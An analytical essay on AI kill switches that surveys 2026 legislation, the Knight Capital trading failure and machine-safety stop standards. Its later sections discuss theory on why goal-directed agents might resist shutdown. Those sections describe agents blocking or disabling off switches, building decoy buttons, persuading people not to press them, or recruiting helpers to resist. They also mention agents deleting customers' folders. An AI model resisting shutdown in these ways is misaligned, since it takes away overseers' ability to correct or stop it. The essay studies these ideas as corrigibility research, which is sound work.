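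The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that a company that did not comply could face civil or criminal penalties. Because the power covers development and internal use, it closes the gap for unreleased models. It also applies whether the risk comes from malfunction or resistance, and it allows an order before any harm occurs. The drawback is that the official has more discretion than under Lieu's bill, because the official has to predict a catastrophe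 rather than establish that something has already happened.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress has set up a federal agency to oversee it. According to Crowell & Moring, one of the criteria for superintelligence is the ability to continue operating even if a human tries to shut the system down. Lieu's bill treats interference with a shutdown as grounds for stopping a model, while this bill would treat the ability to withstand one as part of the case for never releasing it. A ban is at least consistent with that criterion, because an off switch wouldn't work on a system that meets it. But the ability to keep operating depends on the surroundings as well as the model, so the same weights might survive a shutdown on a badly secured network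 but not on a well secured one.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee when Broadband Breakfast reported on it on November 26. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, when unpassed bills lapse and must be reintroduced. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts Kennedy's bill as one of two AI safety bills that Republican senators blocked from the fast track in September. Kennedy had told Everett and Gold that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections, and likely in the session that followed them too.

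The FRONTIER Act had changed the most from its original text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The two versions differ on whether federal law should override state law. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding new substantive obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline would let states keep rules that protect people better than the federal ones. Lieu also opposes letting federal law limit how strict state rules can be. Shutdown duties are not among the three subjects that Broadband Breakfast lists, so a state might have been able to pass a shutdown requirement like the one in SB 1047 even under the original version, though courts would have had to decide which state laws the bill blocked.

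The next Congress may be more open to AI regulation. Democrats won both chambers in November, and House Democrats chose Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in the House. Crowell & Moring's summary of his plans lists safety requirements, independently verified standards and fines, but no specific shutdown duty. On December 4 the Associated Press reported no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final law (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, carried by WPXI).

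Kill switches have unusually broad support for an AI rule. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that on October 8 Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, both endorsed a mandatory one while rejecting any slowdown in AI development. These positions are compatible because being able to shut a system down does not commit anyone to doing so. Lieu again cited both kinds of problem, that a system might go rogue and that it might turn out to have capabilities nobody expected. MeriTalk also reports that Oregon's governor took an easier route than legislation in September by ordering safeguards for the state's own purchases of AI, including consideration of a kill switch for certain systems.

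### Europe's stop button and Montana's missing one

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes a shutdown requirement for "high-risk" systems, whatever the size of the model. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on what people use it for, such as hiring, border control or running critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

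Article 14 uses the language of machine safety. An operator who stops a press wants the hydraulics locked, and an operator who stops a system that balances a power grid wants something else to take over the balancing. The requirement does not depend on the system having goals, and it gives the switch to someone close to the harm. Governor Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored the setting in which a system was deployed would not apply to it. But Article 14 covers only one system in one setting. If a hospital stops its diagnostic tool, the same underlying model can keep running in other products.

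For general-purpose models, Article 93 of the Act lets the European Commission request that a provider take measures to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Article 93 leaves the means to the provider and does not itself require anyone to build a shutdown capability. The lack of such a requirement hardly matters for a hosted model, but a recall of published weights could work only where people holding copies were willing to comply.

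Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the state's power to restrict people's private use of computing resources, but the bill as first introduced also included a shutdown duty. Anyone who deployed AI to control critical infrastructure would have had to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted law instead requires the deployer to develop a risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. A sensible policy might well include a way to shut off the AI, but the law does not require it.

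It is a pity, because the Montana clause had a modest and useful aim. It was meant only to ensure that people could run the power station without the AI, whether or not the model continued to exist. That would help against a broken controller, and also against one that resisted, provided that the manual controls did not pass through any software the AI could alter.

### What companies have promised

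Voluntary commitments have mostly concerned the decision to stop, and the best-known promise came before nearly all of the bills described here. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies each agreed to set their own thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A company can do this by not training or releasing the model, which needs no special engineering. The companies did not promise to be able to halt a model that is already running. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, record that by September 2026, 20 governments and the European Union had adopted a statement of their own, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.

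Anthropic made a more specific halting commitment in 2023, when it pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures failed to keep up with their capabilities. It removed that pledge in 2026. Outsiders could no longer hold the company to pausing, but it was no less able to halt its models, and a few months later it could still withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every customer.

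Companies have also paused without a standing commitment to do so. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September 2026 and joined Anthropic in pledging to slow development, according to Lau and colleagues' September roundup. These were real decisions, arguably worth more than a promise about hypothetical thresholds. But a company that pauses at its own discretion can still resume when it chooses, and a shutdown law of the kind Kennedy proposed would not change this.

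Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to addressing resistance directly. In September 2025 the company extended it to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Under the framework, the company looks for reasoning abilities that would let a model undermine human control, and adds safeguards when they appear, such as automated monitoring of the model's reasoning. This is closer to a plan for protecting an ability the company already has than a promise to build an off switch or to use one. Interference of this kind would trigger an emergency order under Lieu's bill, while the framework treats it as a risk to prepare for. Preparation is more useful if it works, because a shutdown order achieves little once the model can defeat it.

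The White House accord of September 29, 2026 promises even less about shutdown. President Trump signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to WPXI, it is voluntary and focuses largely on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Such audits neither give a company the ability to shut down a model nor commit it to doing so, but they could still be valuable if they tested whether its shutdown procedures work. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump followed the accord with a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who said it would assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

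Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches in a BBC interview on September 14. USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* quotes him as saying that society "might want to eventually pass rules around" them. His remark doesn't commit Anthropic to anything.

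## The case for a shutdown capability when machines merely fail

The case for an off switch does not need a system that fights back. It can rest on ordinary failure alone, and then it has four premises:

1. Complex systems fail in ways that their makers did not foresee.
2. Some of these failures do harm for as long as the system runs.
3. Stopping such a system sooner limits the harm.
4. The means of stopping it must exist before the failure begins.

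If all four are true, a developer needs a shutdown capability even if the worst AI systems ever do is malfunction. Factory engineers and financial regulators have long acted on versions of this argument, and one stock-market accident is a test of every part of it.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, later brought a case against Knight, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail what went wrong.

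Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market, contained a feature called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. A counter had stopped the feature once it filled a customer's order, but in 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, but a technician did not install it on one of the eight servers. When flagged orders arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

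The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million.

The SEC pointed out that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the accident, but one can say something similar about most accidents afterwards. Knight had reviewed its controls several times without considering that the router itself might malfunction. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, and it fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders. More careful checks would reduce the number of failures, but the first premise holds as long as they miss some.

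The second premise is true of Knight's router, which did more damage with every minute it ran, but not of every failure. If an AI agent sends one mistaken payment, or a model gives somebody working instructions for a weapon, the model's part in the harm is over before anyone can shut it down, and a shutdown only prevents it from happening again.

### Harm as a rate multiplied by time

For failures that do harm continuously, a simple model is enough:

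harm = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, it would have lost about $50 million if it had stopped the router after five minutes. This estimate is rough, because the rate may not have been constant and the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares.

We don't know exactly how the 45 minutes divide among the three terms, but the SEC's findings suggest that detection was not the main problem after trading began. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening of the market, in an account with a $2 million limit that Knight had not connected to any automatic control. The tool they were watching sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal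 system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight then tried to find the cause while the router continued to trade. It had no procedure for halting the router when the router itself malfunctioned, and no guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. So the third premise applies to stopping a system, but not to every intervention. Disconnecting the router would have worked even without the correct diagnosis that a repair requires. This is also the best reason to be able to stop a whole system, even when only one part of it is broken.

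The fourth premise holds even though every computer can be unplugged. Knight did eventually stop the router, so some means of stopping it must have existed, but nobody can work out whom to ask, what to disconnect and what else will break while losing $10 million a minute. Knight had automatic shutdowns that took effect when losses passed a limit for certain strategies of one trading group, but it had not built one for the router.

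The formula also shows that a switch alone may achieve little. Suppose the company with 10,000 coding agents, which together wipe 10,000 folders a minute, takes 20 minutes to notice the problem, 30 to agree on a shutdown and 10 to carry it out. Its customers lose 600,000 folders. An instantaneous switch would save 100,000 of these, while a rule agreed in advance about when to use the switch could save up to 300,000. A law that requires only the technical ability to stop a model may therefore reduce just the shortest of the three delays. SB 1047 also dealt with the decision, by making developers write down their conditions for a shutdown. Detection can take longest of all. OpenAI needed four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents.

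Whether the law should require a shutdown capability is a separate question. Knight was losing its own money and had every reason to build a better switch, but it failed to, which suggests that self-interest isn't always enough. Regulators usually have a stronger case for requiring a safeguard when a failure also harms outsiders, and Knight's failure affected people besides its customers and shareholders. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent. Some other traders got worse prices as a result, and others got better ones.

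### Stop rules for presses and trading programs

The international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, covers almost all machines, with exceptions for hand-held ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), a single human action must trigger the stop, which must override every other function in every operating mode. The machine must then stay stopped until somebody deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart it. The hazards listed in an earlier edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), include machinery malfunction, human error and hazards from normal operation, none of which depend on the machine having goals.

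The main American rule for automated trading is the SEC's market-access rule, adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers with market access to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. The SEC interpreted the rule's general duty to manage risk as requiring clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, though the rule does not explicitly require a kill switch. The EU's rule is more explicit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, says in its *MiFID II MiFIR market structures Q&A* (2017) that this ability is essential, particularly when "an algorithm is not behaving as expected".

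These rules differ in how fast a stop has to be. Machine designers use three stop categories from another standard, IEC 60204-1. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* defines them as follows:

- category 0 immediately removes power from the parts that move the machine
- category 1 uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then removes it
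- category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power available

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, according to a manual by the motor manufacturer JVL that restates the standard. Category 1, the slower option, exists because a heavy spinning wheel may take longer to stop if its power is cut than if it is braked.

In trading, even a quick human may be too slow, so regulators want some controls to act automatically. The American rule requires controls that can block a bad order before it reaches the market. The European rule requires alerts within five seconds of a relevant event and a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on. The throttle would probably have helped Knight more than the kill functionality, which cancels orders that are still waiting.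 Knight's orders had already produced millions of completed trades, which cancelling the remaining orders would not have undone.

The rules also aim to keep the safeguard separate from what it guards against. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control at the last point before orders left the router, such as one that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. In Europe, the trader responsible for an algorithm must monitor it, and so must a risk-control function that does not report to that trader. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders, including at the request of a member that is technically unable to do so itself. SB 1047 likewise included a separate duty for data centres.

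The European trading rule is most demanding about testing. Every year, firms must test their arrangements for shutting down an algorithm. They must also check that their controls, including the kill functionality, can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Under the American rule, a broker must review its controls at least once a year and its chief executive must certify them. Knight did both. Its first assessment mostly listed the controls it already had and confirmed that they worked, and its chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply. Neither the assessment nor the certificate could reveal a missing control. The AI Kill Switch Act could easily produce similar paperwork, because it does not require companies to test their switches before an emergency.

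The European Union's Machinery Regulation, one of the newer machinery laws, has special requirements for machines that learn, which it describes as having "self-evolving behaviour". People must be able to correct these machines at all times. Manufacturers must also prevent changes to a machine's settings that could create a hazard, even if the machine generates the changes itself while learning. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, but the opponents considered here are human. The regulation also requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command, whatever the cause. That wording would cover a robot whose software rewrote its own stop routine, whether or not the robot wanted to keep running.

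### Probability of failure on demand

An emergency stop is rarely used, so it can break without anyone noticing. Safety engineers therefore measure its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed.

Suppose a stop relay breaks silently at an average rate of λ per year, and a technician tests it every T years and replaces it if it has broken. If λT is small, the chance that the relay is broken rises roughly linearly from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one, so it averages about λT/2. With yearly tests, a relay that breaks once in 20 years on average will fail about one in every 40 times it is needed. Monthly tests reduce that to about one in 480.

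Suppose the machine needs an emergency stop once every two years. If we multiply that rate by the chance that the relay is broken, we find that with yearly tests the machine will need a stop and not get one about once in 80 years. This assumes that the relay is no more likely to be broken on the day the machine goes wrong than on any other day.

The assumption is usually reasonable for a press and its stop relay. Engineers can give the relay its own wiring and power supply, and a jam in the press doesn't corrode the relay's contacts. A relay also behaves the same way in a test as in an emergency, so test results are good evidence of what will happen. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* lists independence among the characteristics of a layer of protection. It also notes that several causes may lead to the same hazardous event, so one layer can respond to several scenarios. A designer who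 has prepared for the event doesn't need a complete list of its causes.

Engineers know that switches meant to be independent can share a cause of failure. Two switches that each fail on one demand in 100 will both fail on one in 10,000 if their failures are independent. But if a tenth of each switch's failures come from something they share, such as a power supply, they will fail together roughly once in 1,000 demands. The main standard on such protection systems (IEC 2010) provides a method for estimating the effect of these common causes in hardware.

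Knight's router is an example in software. Power Peg's safeguard, the counter, was part of the same program, and engineers disabled it while reorganising that program. A shutdown command that depends on the model's own software is exposed to the same kind of mistake, which engineers can mostly avoid by putting the stop outside that software. If a system's behaviour can itself make the switch fail, the failures are correlated in a different way, and multiplying the two figures is harder to justify.

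### Fail-safes for a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply this engineering tradition to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the picture of it as a potentially superintelligent species. They think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is training the model to behave well and relying on that training for safety. The other is having a person approve every action, which they expect to become a formality or to lose out to less safe competitors.

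They recommend a range of measures in between, many of them from older fields. Fail-safes put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a preset threshold. They also recommend monitoring, backup components and the security principle of "least privilege", which gives a program only the access it needs. Nearly all of these could have helped Knight. A circuit breaker on its $2 million account would have almost eliminated the time spent deciding whether to stop.

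Their position shows that one can want strong means of stopping AI while doubting that it will ever resist. But it doesn't lead directly to a law like SB 1047, because most of these safeguards belong in a particular product, where somebody knows what normal operation looks like and can set a sensible threshold. A hospital with a good circuit breaker on its diagnostic tool may have little need for the developer to stop the underlying model everywhere. The developer's switch is more useful when the same fault appears in thousands of products at once, or when their owners have not installed safeguards.

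### When stopping is not safe

A fail-safe works by putting a system into a safe state, and switching it off does not always do that. If software is steering a car on a motorway, shutting it off abruptly may cause the crash that the switch was meant to prevent.

Older stop rules already address the risk that stopping causes harm. ISO requires that an emergency stop not create additional hazards, and suggests that a machine may need a predetermined shutdown sequence. The European trading rule requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. For a car, the equivalent of a category 1 stop would be to slow down and pull over.

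The harm formula can help an operator choose between an abrupt stop and an orderly one. Suppose an abrupt stop would do $2 million of damage, while an orderly handover would do none but take 15 minutes longer. If the fault costs $50,000 a minute, the extra 15 minutes cost $750,000 and the handover is better. If the fault costs $1 million a minute, the delay costs $15 million and the operator should stop the system at once. The two options break even at about $133,000 a minute.

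Nobody wants to do this calculation in an emergency, so ISO requires designers to work out the effects of a stop beforehand and build it so that the person deciding to use it need not consider them. The objection is a good one against a crude switch, but not against having a means of stopping, because an operator who can hand over from a faulty grid controller to a backup is in a better position than one who can only leave it running.

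ISO's solution is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. The maker of a press can choose a stop category because it knows what the press does, but the developer of a model may not know whether a customer uses it to write advertisements or to help run a grid, and no single way of stopping suits both. The developer also cannot build a backup inside the customer's control room. Whoever connects the model to the grid has to do that, and would need to even if no law required an off switch, because data centres lose power and cables break. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires that machines not become hazardous when their power supply or network connection fails. A machine that meets this requirement should also remain safe when a developer cuts off the model it relies on, though customers who depend on the model for their work may still suffer.

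## Why a system with goals might resist being stopped

A jam in a press doesn't affect its stop relay, so an engineer can treat a jam and a relay failure as separate problems. The engineer can't as easily assume this about a system that pursues a goal and can affect its own off switch. A shutdown would usually keep the system from reaching its goal, so the system might interfere with the switch.

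### Staying on as a means to an end

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this idea with Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that even a robot indifferent to whether it lives or dies has a reason to avoid dying if dying would leave its job undone. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, puts the argument more briefly as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

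The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a general form in 2012, and it is now called instrumental convergence. Some means, such as continuing to exist, raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. Avoiding shutdown is one way to continue to exist, so a system might resist being stopped even if nobody programmed it to value survival.

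The argument doesn't apply to every program. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent them if they tried, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. To resist, a system needs some understanding that it could be shut down, a goal that shutdown would frustrate, and a way to interfere. Thornley suggests that readers who dislike talk of machines knowing and wanting can substitute "acts like it knows" and "acts like it wants", which doesn't affect the argument.

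Thorstad objects that the conclusion still needs another premise, because an agent may have several goals, and one may be to respect what people want. A coding agent whose goals are to tidy folders and to obey the company's engineers has one reason to keep running and another to stop when the engineers tell it to. What the agent does depends on how much weight each goal has, which Bostrom's thesis doesn't specify.

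### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

In their 2015 work on corrigibility, Nate Soares and colleagues asked whether designers could adjust an agent's goals so that it would let people switch it off, without otherwise changing its behavior.

Suppose an agent expects to score 10 points if it keeps running and 6 if it stops. It then has a reason to block its off switch. If its designers add a bonus of 5 points for stopping, it scores 11 by stopping and has a reason to press the switch itself. Only a bonus of exactly 4 removes both incentives, and the bonus needed changes whenever the difference between the two expected scores changes.

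Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the best Soares and colleagues could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown or to protect the switch, so it might remove the switch if the switch were even slightly in its way.

### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried a different approach. Their robot's goal is to do what is good for a particular person, but it is unsure what that is. In their off-switch game, the robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

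Suppose the robot thinks that its plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching off is worth 0. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, the robot's options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- waiting for a person who never errs: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- waiting for a person who errs with probability *e*: 0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*

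Waiting is better than acting if 8 − 12*e* is more than 4, so *e* must be below one third. The person's decision is valuable to the robot because it carries information about whether the plan is good. If the person decides at random, the decision carries no such information, and waiting is worth only 2, compared with 4 for acting.

A robot that is more confident in its plan tolerates fewer mistakes from the person overseeing it. If it puts the chance of a good plan at 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so it defers only to someone who is wrong less than about one time in ten. An agent that assumes its objective is right is therefore the hardest to correct, because when it is certain that a plan is good, it defers only to someone who is never wrong.

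Deferring is sometimes a mistake. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Designers also cannot simply make every robot very uncertain, because such robots would be of little use. In the paper's simulations, uncertainty beyond what the evidence warranted strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

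The example uses a fixed error rate for simplicity, but the paper's imperfect human errs mostly when little is at stake, which makes waiting more attractive. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the robot know things that the person doesn't. It finds that adding a limited communication channel between the two can make the robot defer less, even though the extra communication never lowers their expected payoff.

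Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why an agent that is uncertain about our preferences might still not defer to us. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain to learn what we actually prefer. The first reason matters because the result of the off-switch game is closely related to a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. That theorem holds for agents that maximise expected utility in the standard way, but an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may sometimes prefer not to learn. The second reason would apply to a robot that thinks people press the button whenever a machine is noisy, because it would treat a press as evidence of noise rather than of what people prefer.

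The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to serve the person's interests. A robot whose only goal was to make paperclips would learn nothing about paperclips from the person's opinion of its plan, so it would have no incentive to wait for that opinion.

### A theorem about shutdown buttons

Thornley imagines an agent with a shutdown button and doesn't assume that the agent wants to help anyone. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Its choice affects only the probability that the button is pressed. For example, that probability might be 50 percent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 percent if it tries to prevent a press, and 90 percent if it tries to cause one.

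The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.
- If it ranks two outcomes equally, it doesn't mind swapping some chance of one for the same chance of the other.
- If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
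- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

An agent that satisfies all six assumptions will always try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button is left unpressed. If it prefers what happens after a press, it will always try to cause one. If it has no preference, it might still tamper with the button by chance. So an agent will reliably leave the button alone only if at least one assumption fails.

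This matters because a second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have preferences about the button. For example, an agent that discovers facts might find between 0 and 5 in a short life and between 0 and 5 in a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when comparing lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can rank every pair of options, either preferring one or being exactly indifferent, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs. In at least 30, it has a preference and so a possible reason to tamper with the button.

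Tampering also takes time and effort, which might deter the agent, but Thornley's third theorem describes when a patient agent will tamper anyway. Suppose an agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and sees no value in an extra idle day. It will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow and find the 101. More patient agents will give up more. Designers cannot simply remove patience, because an agent that never sacrifices anything now for a larger gain later would be nearly useless.

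The assumption about tampering looks easiest to break, since designers could train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley thinks this can be at most part of the solution. An agent trained not to block a button may have learned only not to block that button in that way. It might still build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or get another agent to block it. Its dislike of tampering might also be strong enough in training but too weak when it finds an unusually good opportunity. He argues that nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to rule out either problem.

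### Agents that ignore how long they will run

Thornley (2025) would rather drop the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of options. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent up to when it shuts down. The agent may prefer a short life with five paperclips to a short life with four, but it has no preference between a short life and a long one, however many paperclips either contains.

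Thornley uses "preference" to mean a pattern of behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. People lack some preferences too. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

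The agent might then seem likely to resist shutdown at random. Thornley's answer is that an agent in the real world never chooses between a life that is certainly short and one that is certainly long. Everything it does leaves some chance of each. In one of his examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow a shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| Choice | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down late |
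|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |

An ordinary maximiser expects 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 1.8 from resisting, so it resists. Thornley's agent compares only lives of the same length. For either length, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting, so the agent always allows it, even though it has been taught to care only about paperclips. Under some further conditions, such an agent behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die. That person still saves money and works towards goals, but spends nothing on staying alive.

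To train the agent, designers give it less reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time before shutdown, and prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before. Its best policy is then to vary the length at random. Thornley and colleagues report that this works in tests on simple agents. Thornley expects this training to be easier than training an agent to share human values, because the condition is simple.

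The proof assumes that resisting shutdown requires the agent to give something up, which Thornley thinks is almost always true. One exception is an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block all of them by accident. He concedes that an agent might gain by arranging in advance for a helper to resist on its behalf if it later receives good news, but he expects this to be rarely worthwhile because of what the agent would have to give up.

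Other critics doubt that agents would keep such gaps in their preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the gaps lead agents to make choices that are worse than an available alternative whatever happens, which would give the agents a reason to fill the gaps. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems to the contrary. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid such choices by making a plan and sticking to it.

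### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad accepts that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but denies that they support the fear behind much of this work. The fear is that an agent about to cause human extinction, or something comparably permanent, would resist when people ask it to stop. A theorem about agents that prefer to keep running includes nothing about catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent that resists a routine shutdown may have no reason to resist one that would prevent it.

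In Thornley's theorem, nobody has asked the agent to stop. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which has an unconditional preference for eating something disgusting but a conditional preference for dropping it when told to. A request to shut down could similarly change an agent's preferences, in two ways. First, the request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so the agent may expect better results from stopping. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes may be indifferent to tampering with a shutdown button when nobody has asked for anything, but not when tampering would defy a request. In that case, the theorem's assumption about tampering fails.

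Thornley wrote both papers before Thorstad's, but they suggest an answer to it. A shutdown request is evidence of danger only to an agent that considers the same things dangerous as the people making it. The paperclip agent learns mainly that somebody is about to press the button, which makes it more urgent to prevent that. Thornley's project is a precaution in case training fails to produce an agent that cares about people's wishes. Thorstad can reply that a great many agents are neither perfectly obedient nor totally indifferent to human beings, such as his dog, which doesn't always obey him but isn't going to eat him.

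Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish how likely a catastrophe is, because they leave open what goals trained systems will have. But this criticism weakens the case for a shutdown requirement less than it weakens the case for existential risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, covers incidents far short of extinction. An agent that resists shutdown while deleting customers' files is a problem for such a law, even if it would have stopped before causing extinction. Thorstad's point about requests does apply to these smaller incidents, since an agent that respects requests would also stop deleting files when asked, provided the developer has managed to build such an agent.

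Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, concerns which goals training will produce. They consider an agent in a situation unlike any it met in training. For any set of rewards that makes shutting down the best choice there, they swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state that the agent can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, shutting down is no longer the best choice under the swapped rewards. Both sets of rewards fit the training equally well. If training is equally likely to produce either, and there are many states to swap with, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

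Thorstad rejects the premise that both are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one, and theft doesn't become more likely because there are many other things they could do with the snake. Modern AI systems also carry lessons from one situation to another, though imperfectly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Knowing how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about how it will behave with the values it has. This seems to me the weakest point of these theorems, since developers don't choose goals at random.

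### What the remedy costs

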